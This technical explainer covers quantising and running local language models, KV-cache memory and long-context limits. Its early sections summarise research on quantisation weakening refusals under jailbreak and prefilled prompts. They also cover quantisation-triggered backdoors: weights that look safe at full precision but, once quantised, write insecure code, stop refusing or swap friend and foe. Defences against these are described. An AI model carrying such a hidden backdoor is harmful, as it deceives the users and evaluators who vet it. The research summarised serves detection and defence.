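Quantisation changes almost every weight slightly, so it could weaken refusals by accident. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier research in which compression sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, made from six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. An AI judge counted how often each copy refused harmful requests. The largest change in either direction was:

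| Format | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 |
| GPTQ | 51.4 |
| AWQ | 56.8 |

In seven of the eleven GPTQ and AWQ copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on Kadadekar's main measure, while a standard measure of answer quality stayed level or improved, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the change. Kadadekar also found that the refusal direction in GPTQ and AWQ copies stayed almost parallel to the original model's, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even in copies that had largely stopped refusing.

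These figures do not show whether the effect depends on the particular rounding errors or whether any disturbance of the same size would cause it. Kaya designed an experiment to separate the two explanations, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. In the other test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Qwen2.5-3B then continued with harmful content in 18.0% of cases at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an AI judge. Kaya's own labels suggested a larger rise of 19 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). The third model showed no clear change in either test.

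Kaya then took the rounding error $E$, the difference between the quantised and original weights $W$, and built models with weights

$$W+aE$$

Setting $a=1$ reproduces the quantised model, $a=-1$ reverses the errors, and $a=\tfrac12$ halves them. The behaviour changed almost in proportion to $a$, and reversing the errors reversed the estimated effect. Random errors of the same size, or the real ones in shuffled order, had an average effect close to zero, so the pattern of the errors mattered, not just their size. Even errors of half the size made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant, while its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed.

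The quantised Llama had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points.

Because each conversion has its own errors, results for one copy may not apply to another. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied 5 points less often with jailbreak prompts. The prompts also differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

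The two studies agree on Q4_K_M. Kadadekar found no change above 3 points, and Kaya found no significant change in the two models tested with it. Neither study included a model as large as Qwen3.8-27B, but an ordinary Q4_K_M copy is still unlikely to stop refusing. Single prompts are a poor test of this because, in Kaya's experiment, even 8-bit quantisation changed the verdict on 3–10% of individual prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

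### Models that misbehave only once quantised

Quantisation can also hide a change that somebody made on purpose. Many different 16-bit models round to the same quantised model. In the example above, weights of 0.012 and 0.008 would both become 0.010. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, write the set of models that a quantiser $Q$ cannot tell apart from a model $M$ as

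$$\mathcal E_Q(M)=\{M' : Q(M')=Q(M)\}$$

and prove that models in this set can behave differently from one another at full precision. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a well-behaved 16-bit model that rounds to a badly behaved one. The person who quantises it may be entirely honest.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, first demonstrated the attack on language models, using simple rounding formats. K-quants looked harder to attack, because the weights in a sub-block jointly determine the scale and changing one can affect how the others round. In *Mind the Gap*, the 2025 paper, Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed without predicting the rounding exactly. They built three kinds of attacked model from Llama-3.1-8B, with these results:

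| Measure | Original | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Replies that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the model that wrote insecure code after quantisation looked safer than the original. The researchers also altered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct so that quantisation removed most of its refusals. The altered model complied with none of the harmful requests at full precision and with 75% as a Q4_K_M file, while its MMLU score stayed about the same. One set of weights could target nine K-quant formats at once, though with more variable success, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which file people will download.

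Later attacks are stronger and work on more formats. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes a training method that widens the gap between good and bad behaviour. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested both this method and the 2024 attack on Gemma-2-2B. After quantisation, the model inserted the chosen brand name into 38% of replies with the older attack and 99% with the newer one. *Widening the Gap*, presented at a 2026 conference, extends the threat to GPTQ, AWQ and I-quants by planting outliers in chosen blocks. As in the eight-weight example, an outlier stretches the scale until its neighbours round to zero, which the attacker can plan for. *AGENTQ* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which carry out actions instead of only writing text.

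Dardini and colleagues tested translation models on artificial military messages. An attacked model made no measured errors in telling friend from foe at 16 bits, but after quantisation it swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The attack transferred better to some quantisers than others, and the number of bits alone did not predict where it would work.

One simple defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them, which disrupts the way the attacker set them. This worked against the K-quant attack, but the right amount of noise differed between models, and too much made them less capable. Noise did little against the planted-outlier attack, which in tests by Seo and colleagues succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 59% with noise.

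Their own method, ReQOR, cut this to 0.3%. It runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts, measures how each matrix's output differs from the full-precision matrix's output for the same input, and stores a correction for the differences. The full correction increased the average size of the models in their main tests from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB. A smaller version added only about 3% to model size, and the outlier attack still succeeded 7% of the time. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade ReQOR, and their main tests used formats other than GGUF.

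In all these studies, the researchers built the attacked models themselves. Checks on the 16-bit weights can miss the problem, so it is safer to test the quantised file that will run. Quantising the model at home does not help if the published weights are already compromised. A hidden loss of refusals would hardly matter to someone who wanted an uncensored model, but hidden flaws in the code it writes would. Uncensored models often come from uploaders their users know nothing about.

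## How much memory a long context takes

The weights of a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B take about 17 GB of memory, whatever the length of the conversation. The KV cache takes additional memory, which grows with every token of the prompt and the reply. In some models, the cache for a long document takes more memory than the weights.

### Why a model keeps old keys and values

When a model generates a token, each attention layer uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the runtime stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. It doesn't need to store old queries, because attention uses only the current token's query.

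A layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own short vectors. For every token, it stores one key and one value per key-value head. The size of the cache is therefore

$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times H\times d\times b\times T$$

where 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers that keep a cache, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each, $d$ the length of each head's vectors, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens.

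Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model from 2024, has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads of length 128. At 16 bits per number, each token takes

$$2\times 64\times 8\times 128\times 2=262{,}144\ \text{bytes}=256\ \text{KiB}$$

The cache for Qwen2.5-32B needs 8 GiB for a context of 32,768 tokens and 32 GiB for one of 131,072 (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). The second figure agrees with the rough figure of 30 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model in *Why Turboquant saves DGX twice*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum. The model's 4-bit weights take up about 18.5 GiB, so the cache is larger than the weights beyond around 76,000 tokens.

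Qwen3.8-27B also has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a cache. According to the model card from Qwen, each of these has 4 key-value heads of length 256:

$$2\times 16\times 4\times 256\times 2=65{,}536\ \text{bytes}=64\ \text{KiB}$$

The cache takes 2 GiB at 32,768 tokens, 8 GiB at 131,072 and 16 GiB at 262,144, the longest context the model supports without special scaling. Each caching layer stores as much per token as one in Qwen2.5-32B, because 4 key-value heads of 256 dimensions hold the same number of values as 8 heads of 128. The fourfold saving therefore comes entirely from the 48 layers that keep no cache.

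Hardware Corner, a website about computers for local models, measured the total memory use of Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model whose architecture Qwen3.8 builds on. With 4-bit weights, the model used 16 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17 GB at 16,000. The formula predicts an increase of about 0.75 GiB, which is consistent with the rounded measurements.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a server can share one copy of the weights among many users, but every active conversation needs its own cache. At home, this matters mainly when a coding agent runs several tasks at once.

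### Attention designs with smaller caches

In the original transformer design, every query head had its own key-value head. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one. Qwen3.8-27B has 24 query heads and 4 key-value heads per caching layer, so six query heads share each key-value head, and the cache is a sixth of the size it would otherwise be. Sharing keys leaves the query heads less room to specialise, but the loss of quality is usually small at this level of sharing. Nearly all recent open-weight models use grouped-query attention or a method that saves more memory.

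Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed vector $c_t$ per token in place of separate keys and values for each head. The model calculates the compressed vector from the token's residual stream $x_t$ and expands it again when needed:

$$c_t=W_{\text{down}}\,x_t,\qquad k_t=W_K\,c_t,\qquad v_t=W_V\,c_t$$

DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. Of these, 64 record the token's position and have to be kept separate from the compressed part. *KV Cache on 16 GB GPUs* reports DeepSeek's own figure of a roughly 93% smaller cache than in a comparable conventional model, with competitive quality. This design requires extra arithmetic and more complicated code, and features that a runtime offers for ordinary attention may not work with it.

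Sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens, so the runtime can discard older keys and values. In gpt-oss-120b, 18 of the 36 layers have a window of 128 tokens. The cache for these layers stops growing at 4.5 MiB, while the other 18 layers keep the keys and values for every token. Information from the first page of a long report can reach the end of the text only through the full-attention layers, or by passing from window to window through successive layers.

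Hybrid models such as Qwen3.8-27B replace attention in most layers with a form of linear attention. Each Gated DeltaNet head keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which it updates with every token:

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad \text{output}_t=S_t q_t$$

The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, fades old content. The term in brackets erases some of what the matrix held under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value there. The model calculates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the token, so it can keep some things for a long time and overwrite others quickly. The 48 layers each have 48 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number this comes to 144 MiB, as much as the ordinary cache takes for 2,300 tokens, and it stays the same at any context length. But a matrix of fixed size cannot hold 200,000 tokens exactly, and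 new entries blur old ones. The 16 full-attention layers look up exact details, such as a telephone number early in the prompt.

| Model | Design | Cache per token at 16 bits | At 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Grouped-query attention | 256 KiB | 32 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 69 KiB | 8.6 GiB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Grouped-query and linear attention | 64 KiB | 8 GiB |
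| gpt-oss-120b | Grouped-query attention, half with sliding windows | 36 KiB | 4.5 GiB |

The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how much memory a long context takes. DeepSeek-V3 has about 24 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, but its cache is almost the same size. Developers fix all these choices before training, and users can't change them afterwards.

### Working memory and FlashAttention

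The runtime also needs memory for intermediate results. By default, llama.cpp processes a prompt in batches of 512 tokens, according to the August 2026 manual page for *llama-server*, its server program, as packaged for Debian Linux. If the program reserves room for a 32-bit score for each of the 248,320 vocabulary entries, for every token in a batch, the scores alone take about half a gigabyte.

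Attention scores could take far more. With 24 query heads, 512 new tokens and a context of 131,072, a single layer produces 1.6 billion scores, or 6 GiB at 32 bits. FlashAttention avoids storing them all. It goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps only three running results for each query: the highest score so far $m$, a sum $\ell$ and a weighted total of the values $o$. When it meets a new score $s_j$ with value $v_j$, it updates them as follows:

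$$m'=\max(m,s_j),\qquad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+e^{s_j-m'},\qquad o'=e^{m-m'}o+e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

At the end, $o/\ell$ is the same weighted average that the ordinary softmax would give, apart from tiny rounding differences, so FlashAttention does not reduce accuracy. It is usually faster because the GPU moves less data, but it does not shrink the cache. llama.cpp has supported it since April 2024, and its server now turns it on automatically where the hardware allows.

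### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Runtimes can quantise the cache in much the same way as the weights, but they have to do it as each new token arrives. llama.cpp stores the cache at 16 bits per number by default. Its Q8_0 format, at 8.5 bits per number including scales, cuts Qwen3.8-27B's cache from 64 to 34 KiB per token, and Q4_0 cuts it to 18 KiB. Keys and values can use different formats.

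Outliers are the main difficulty, as they are with weights. In March 2026 Gerganov, in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization*, proposed a remedy for llama.cpp, and the project adopted it on 1 April. The program multiplies queries, keys and values by a rotation matrix $R$ before storing keys and values. Rotation leaves the attention scores alone, and the program can undo its effect on the output:

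$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk)=q\cdot k,\qquad R^{\top}\sum_s a_s\,(Rv_s)=\sum_s a_s v_s$$

Gerganov's rotation uses a Hadamard matrix, which spreads an outlier over many numbers. The four-number version turns (8, 1, 0, −1) into (4, 4, 5, 3), which can be rounded more accurately because it needs a smaller scale.

Gerganov measured perplexity, where lower is better, with the cache in different formats. The program rotates only quantised caches, so the 16-bit column is a baseline without rotation and the next three columns are with rotation.

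| Model | 16-bit | Q8_0 | Q5_0 | Q4_0 | Q4_0 without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.67 | 13.67 | 14.22 | 46.25 | 62.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.32 | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 7.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.79 | 7.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.34 | 8.35 |

An 8-bit cache barely reduces output quality in any of these models. A 4-bit cache severely degrades the smallest one but barely affects Qwen3.5-4B, probably because most of that model's layers, like those of Qwen3.8-27B, don't use a KV cache. Another contributor's tests on Qwen3.5-9B found that 4-bit keys moved the output probabilities further from the original than 4-bit values did, and engineers at AMD also found keys more sensitive. It is therefore safer to reduce the values below 8 bits before the keys. The rotation slows text generation. On one GPU, it made a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts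 model with a 4-bit cache 12% slower with an empty context and 7% slower at 32,768 tokens.

These tests used ordinary text, and one participant in the discussion asked what would happen at 100,000 tokens, where errors might build up. Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested this in vLLM in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. TurboQuant is a Google method that also starts with a rotation and reduces precision to 3 or 4 bits. Google says it cuts cache memory at least sixfold, as quoted in Kaitchup's *TurboQuant*.

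Kurtić and colleagues at the software company Red Hat found smaller savings and a large loss of accuracy at 3 bits. On a test of finding the right passage in conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 45.8% with a 16-bit cache, 43.1% with an 8-bit floating-point one (FP8), 42.3% with 4-bit TurboQuant and 31.2% with 3-bit TurboQuant. The gap between 16-bit and FP8 was within the margin of error. Most of the 3-bit loss came at 128,000 tokens and above, so errors do seem to build up with length. On mathematics and coding problems that needed long reasoning, the 3-bit versions lost up to about 20 points.

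The 4-bit version of TurboQuant held up to 3.4 times as many tokens as a 16-bit cache, but lost 1 to 4 points on most tests. All versions of TurboQuant ran at 66–80% of the 16-bit throughput, because the GPU has to unpack the cache before using it. FP8 doubled the capacity without reducing speed, and Kurtić and colleagues recommend it as the default. They tested on data-centre GPUs. TurboQuant in vLLM did not yet support sliding-window or hybrid models, so Qwen3.8-27B may tolerate low-bit caches better than the models they tested.

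llama.cpp has the rotation but, as of August 2026, not TurboQuant's own formats. Debian's manual page lists 4-, 5- and 8-bit cache formats and none from TurboQuant. Gerganov had added the rotation "in anticipation of the incoming flood of vibe generated PRs implementing TurboQuant", meaning contributions written largely by AI. One such proposal, elusznik's *ggml : add CPU TurboQuant KV cache types*, was still open in early April. In a test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an unofficial version of llama.cpp with a 3.5-bit TurboQuant cache had a perplexity of 6.69. The official program had 6.60 with a rotated Q4_0 cache and 6.58 at 16 bits. That unofficial version was an early one and may have left out part of the method.

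Developers disagree about how much the missing part of TurboQuant matters. This part, known as QJL, is a 1-bit correction for the error that remains after rounding. One commenter on Gerganov's proposal called it extremely important, because rotation and rounding alone give biased attention scores. AMD's engineers tried it and left it out of their default 4-bit version, since it slowed the program down without improving accuracy. At least at 4 bits, measured accuracy is a better guide to whether QJL is needed than the argument about bias.

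Research methods use even fewer bits. *RotateKV* describes a 2-bit cache that raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-13B by less than 0.3. LLaMA-2, released in 2023, has a context of only 4,096 tokens, so this result is weak evidence of how a 2-bit cache would perform in a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

### What fits on 16, 24 and 32 GB

A long conversation needs memory for the weights, the cache, working memory and the desktop. *Hardware & VRAM Budgeting*, part of the documentation for the Vulkan graphics standard, puts the desktop's share at 1.5–2 GB. The table below sets aside a total of 2.5 GiB for the desktop, working memory and Qwen3.8-27B's fixed DeltaNet matrices, and shows the longest context that fits in the rest of the card's memory. Graphics cards sold as 16, 24 or 32 GB hold that many GiB.

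| Card | Weights | Tokens with a 16-bit cache | Tokens with an 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 3 bits per weight (9.7 GiB) | 62,000 | 117,000 |
| 24 GB | 4.9 bits, Q4_K_M (15.9 GiB) | 92,000 | 174,000 |
| 32 GB | 4.9 bits, Q4_K_M (15.9 GiB) | 224,000 | 262,144 (the model's limit) |
| 32 GB | 6.6 bits, Q6_K (21.4 GiB) | 133,000 | 251,000 |

A Q4_K_M file leaves no usable space for context on a 16 GB card, so the user has to use lower-quality weights or keep part of the model in main memory. The blog The Autodidacts got its best results on such a card with weights of roughly 3 bits and a heavily quantised cache. On a 24 GB card, Qwen2.5-32B with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache would have room for only about 12,000 tokens, compared with 92,000 for Qwen3.8-27B.

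Users' reports are consistent with these calculations. On the discussion page for Unsloth's copies of the model, people describe contexts of 64,000 tokens on a 16 GB card, 150,000 on a 24 GB card and 215,000 on two 16 GB cards with 5-bit weights. The second and third would not fit with a 16-bit cache and weights at Q4_K_M or above, so those users probably quantised the cache. *Qwen3.8-27B Custom Mixed-Tensor GGUF Quantizations* provides files small enough for 16 GB cards, which its uploader expects to run at full context on 24 GB with an 8-bit cache. That cache takes 8.5 GiB, which leaves about 13 GiB for the weights.

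Small differences in memory use matter near the limit. In njannasch's *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, a mixture-of-experts model with weights of about 3 bits just reached its full context of 262,000 tokens on a consumer card. Its predecessor had not, but the newer model's file was some 700 MB smaller and a newer llama.cpp version used memory more efficiently. Plugging the monitor into a different graphics chip can free a similar amount or more. For Qwen3.8-27B, each GiB holds about 16,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache. At that precision, the million-token context that Qwen describes as possible with scaling would need 61 GiB for the cache alone.

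### Moving the cache to main memory

llama.cpp can keep the cache in the computer's main memory while the weights stay on the GPU. One uploader of a Qwen3.8-27B file of 17.77 GB recommends this for contexts of 256,000 tokens, with at least 24 GB on the graphics card and 64 GB of main memory. The drawback is speed, because attention reads the whole cache for every new token. At full length that is 16 GiB, and main memory delivers data several times more slowly than a graphics card's own. Quantising the cache helps here too, since there is less to read. For this model, an 8-bit cache and slightly smaller weights on the GPU are probably the better way to use a 24 GB card.

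With a mixture-of-experts model, llama.cpp can leave the experts in main memory and keep the attention layers and the cache on the GPU. This slows the model less than moving a dense model's weights to main memory would, because each token uses only a few experts.

### Reusing a cached prompt

The runtime processes only the part of a prompt that is not yet in the cache, so the second question about a long contract gets a much faster answer than the first. The cached text has to match the new prompt exactly from the first token, because each key and value depends on the tokens before it. If a system prompt starts with the current time, the whole cache becomes useless a minute later, but the time can go at the end of the prompt without causing this problem.

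llama.cpp's server can also save the caches of earlier conversations to main memory, up to 8 GiB by default, and bring them back when the user returns to one. For Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits, 8 GiB holds about 131,000 tokens. Programs for larger servers move old caches to main memory or to disk in a similar way, as a handbook from the software company Modular describes.

Hybrid models make it harder to return to an earlier point in a conversation. With ordinary attention, the runtime can do this by discarding the cache entries after that point. A DeltaNet matrix blends all earlier tokens, so the runtime cannot remove just the most recent ones. llama.cpp therefore saves copies of the state, called checkpoints. By default it keeps up to 32 for each conversation, at least 8,192 tokens apart. When a user edits an old message, the server returns to the last checkpoint before the edit and reprocesses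 everything after it. For Qwen3.8-27B, 32 copies of the matrices would take 4.5 GiB of main memory. Sliding-window layers have a similar problem because they discard older entries.

Reasoning models can also lose their cached prompt because they write a long chain of thought before each answer, which many chat templates remove from the next prompt. From that point on, the text no longer matches the cache. Qwen3.8-27B's template keeps the reasoning by default, which Qwen says is partly to make better use of the cache, but the context then fills up sooner.

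### Dropping old tokens

When a conversation outgrows its context window, the runtime can delete old entries from the cache and continue. llama.cpp's version of this, called context shift, discards a block of older tokens, often keeping those at the very beginning, and renumbers the positions of the rest. It is off by default in the llama.cpp server. The model no longer has access to the deleted text, but some traces of it remain because the keys and values still in the cache were computed while it was there.

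The simplest way to shrink the cache is to delete the oldest tokens first. However, the first few tokens of a text often receive a lot of attention regardless of their content, and removing them can make the output incoherent, which is one reason to keep them. Newer methods are more selective. *CONF-KV* (2026) describes a cache that shrinks when the model is confident about its next token and keeps more when it is not, so memory use varies within a fixed range over a long reply. In a test on GPT-2, the researchers removed the previous 256 tokens at 1,200 points and measured how much the predictions changed. They changed less when the model was more confident, with a correlation of −0.77. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, though, and no rule based on the current token can rule out that a deleted token will be needed to answer a later question. Quantising the cache keeps all the tokens, but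 at lower precision.

Many chat programs and coding agents avoid the problem by summarising old messages and starting again with the summary. This loses details too, but the user can read the summary and see what is missing.

### How running out of memory looks to the user

llama.cpp normally reserves the whole cache when it loads a model, so a context that is too long fails at the start rather than halfway through a conversation. As oobabooga's *A formula that predicts GGUF VRAM usage* explains, a user who puts too many layers on the GPU or sets the context too high gets an out-of-memory error, and the program crashes.

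Newer versions try to prevent this. By default, the server adjusts any settings the user has not specified, aiming to leave 1 GiB free on each GPU. It may shorten the context to as little as 4,096 tokens or leave some layers in main memory. The user then sees no error, but the model may run slowly or reject a long document. The server does not change a context length that the user has set explicitly, so loading can still fail.

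One user on Unsloth's discussion page reported that Qwen3.8-27B loaded successfully but crashed as soon as it began generating text. Possible causes include too little room for working memory and a software bug. Reading an image can also push a nearly full card over its memory limit, because the vision part of the model needs additional memory.

An out-of-memory error can have causes other than a long context. In *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage*, a thread on vLLM's forum, someone with a 32 GB card could not run a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B with a context of only 16,000 tokens. The model had already taken up about 24 GB. If its cache uses as much memory per token as Qwen3.8-27B's, 16,000 tokens need only 1 GiB, so shortening the context further would hardly have helped. vLLM also reserves memory for large batches and precompiled GPU operations, and reducing those reservations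 is more likely to help.

On Windows, Nvidia's driver can move data to main memory when the card is full, and the only symptom is a sudden drop in speed. A Mac, or a computer running the model on its CPU, may start swapping memory to disk, which slows down every other program too. Linux sometimes kills the process, and the chat window shows only a lost-connection error.

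## How much of the context window a model can use well

Context length has three separate limits, which people often treat as one: the window the developer advertises, the number of tokens the computer has memory for, and the length up to which the model answers accurately. For Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba advertises 262,144 tokens, or about a million with scaling. A 24 GB graphics card running a Q4_K_M copy with a 16-bit cache has room for about 92,000. The length up to which the model stays accurate depends on the task, and only tests can show it.

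*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) lists advertised context windows of 128,000 tokens for gpt-oss and up to a million for the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series and for DeepSeek-V4.

### How rotation encodes position

The dot product between a query and a key takes no account of word order. On its own, it would give the same score to a matching word three tokens back and to one 30,000 tokens back. Most open-weight models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE). The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $i$ turns by

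$$\theta_i=b^{-2i/D}$$

radians per token, where $D$ is the number of rotated dimensions and $b$ is a constant, such as 10,000 in early models. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the pair adds

$$|q_i|\,|k_i|\cos\bigl(\varphi_i+(m-n)\,\theta_i\bigr)$$

to the attention score, where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two points before rotation. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text.

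The pairs turn at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with 128 rotated dimensions and Llama 3's constant of 500,000. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes 5,215 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. Fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring positions apart, while slow pairs hardly turn, so they help it match content over long distances.

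*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head's queries and keys. The other 192 compare content in the same way at any distance.

### Why a model fails beyond its trained length

A model usually copes badly with texts longer than those it was trained on, even if it depends only on relative distance. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) explains why. During training, the fast pairs pass through every angle many times, but the slowest never complete a turn. In a longer text, the slow pairs reach angles that didn't occur in training, and the attention scores become unreliable.

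*TrajLong* (2026) lists a native window of 32,768 tokens for two of the Qwen3 models released in 2025. *Jet-Long* (2026) tested the related Qwen3-8B-Base on long books and measured a perplexity of about 9 at up to 64,000 tokens, 19 at 96,000 and 79 at 128,000. The model kept working somewhat past its native window but had clearly broken down by four times that length.

### Stretching the window

The simplest remedy is position interpolation, which divides every position by a factor $s$. With $s=16$, a text of 64,000 tokens produces the same range of angles as one of 4,000. But neighbouring tokens also end up sixteen times closer together in angle, which makes their order harder for the model to distinguish.

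YaRN treats fast and slow pairs differently. It counts how many turns $r_i$ each pair makes within the trained window, and then changes the pair's speed to

$$\theta_i'=\bigl(1-\gamma(r_i)\bigr)\frac{\theta_i}{s}+\gamma(r_i)\,\theta_i$$

The function $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1 as $r_i$ grows. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues slow down pairs that make less than one turn by the full factor $s$, leave pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged, and blend the two treatments for pairs in between. This preserves information about local word order and keeps the slow pairs within the range of angles seen in training.

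YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by $(0.1\ln s+1)^2$, a formula that Peng and colleagues fitted to the perplexity of LLaMA models. For a fourfold extension ($s=4$), about what Qwen3.8-27B would need for a million tokens, the multiplier is 1.3.

Models lose some accuracy on short tasks when their context window is extended. The original LLaMA 7B scored 35.7% on MMLU. After a sixteenfold extension and brief fine-tuning, it scored 25.9% with position interpolation, barely above chance, and 30.0% with YaRN. The later Llama 2 13B lost less, falling from 55.8% to 52.8%. Extended models also still have a length limit. A Llama 2 model that Peng and colleagues extended to 64,000 tokens worked well at that length, but its perplexity rose from 2.4 to more than 10 at 128,000.

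A fixed scaling factor changes the angles in short prompts too, so it makes sense to leave scaling off unless a text exceeds the native window. Dynamic scaling avoids this problem by raising $s$ only as the text grows. The runtime then has to store keys before rotating them, because every change in $s$ changes the rotation of all earlier keys. Better training can also help. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that a variant of YaRN training raised average accuracy beyond the trained length from 59% to 73% in one comparison. Few home users need any of this for Qwen3.8-27B, because most graphics cards don't have enough memory to use its full native window.

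Rotation can cause errors inside the trained window too. Wu and colleagues describe a query for "country" that scores the key for "France" above the key for "chair" at one distance but below it at another, because the fast pairs have turned. Weakening the fast pairs makes such reversals rarer but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys must have at least one of these problems beyond some length. The proof covers a single attention head, and a real model has hundreds that can share the work. Adjusting the fast pairs without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, so part of the loss at long lengths is avoidable.

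### From needles to harder tests

In the first popular test of long contexts, the model had to find one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text. Most models soon did this almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced 13 harder tasks. Some include several needles or misleading ones. In others, the model must follow a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and so on), list the most common words, or answer a question from one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones. Each model received 500 examples of every task at each length.

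Hsieh and colleagues called a context length effective if the model's average score stayed above 85.6%, Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 |
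| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32K | 16K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 13.8 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 |

All 17 models had a claimed context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed the threshold at that length. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and Llama 3.1 8B missed it at 64,000 tokens by less than one point. The types of error are more informative than whether a model passed. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi's output on one word-counting task was a copy of the worked example in the prompt. In question answering, Yi's answers increasingly came from its training data instead of the text provided.

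RULER's questions mostly share words with the passages that answer them, which helps a model find the answers. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes that help. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden to find the sentence about Yuki.

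Small models do badly on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions are worded differently from the text that holds the answer. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a RULER question-answering task at 32,000 tokens, the same two models scored 77.0% and 75.4%. Asking about a long document in your own words is closer to the NoLiMa test.

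Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Qwen3, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

### Results for current home-sized models

Newer models are much better at finding information in long texts. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including several that fit on a home computer when quantised. The table gives scores at 8,000 tokens and then at 128,000. The recall score combines needle tasks and similar look-ups. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between points and has to find which points connect to a given one. In MRCR, the model gets a long conversation with several similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to one of them.

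| Model | Recall | GraphWalks | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.7 → 94.5 | 42.9 → 33.2 | 73.3 → 29.9 |
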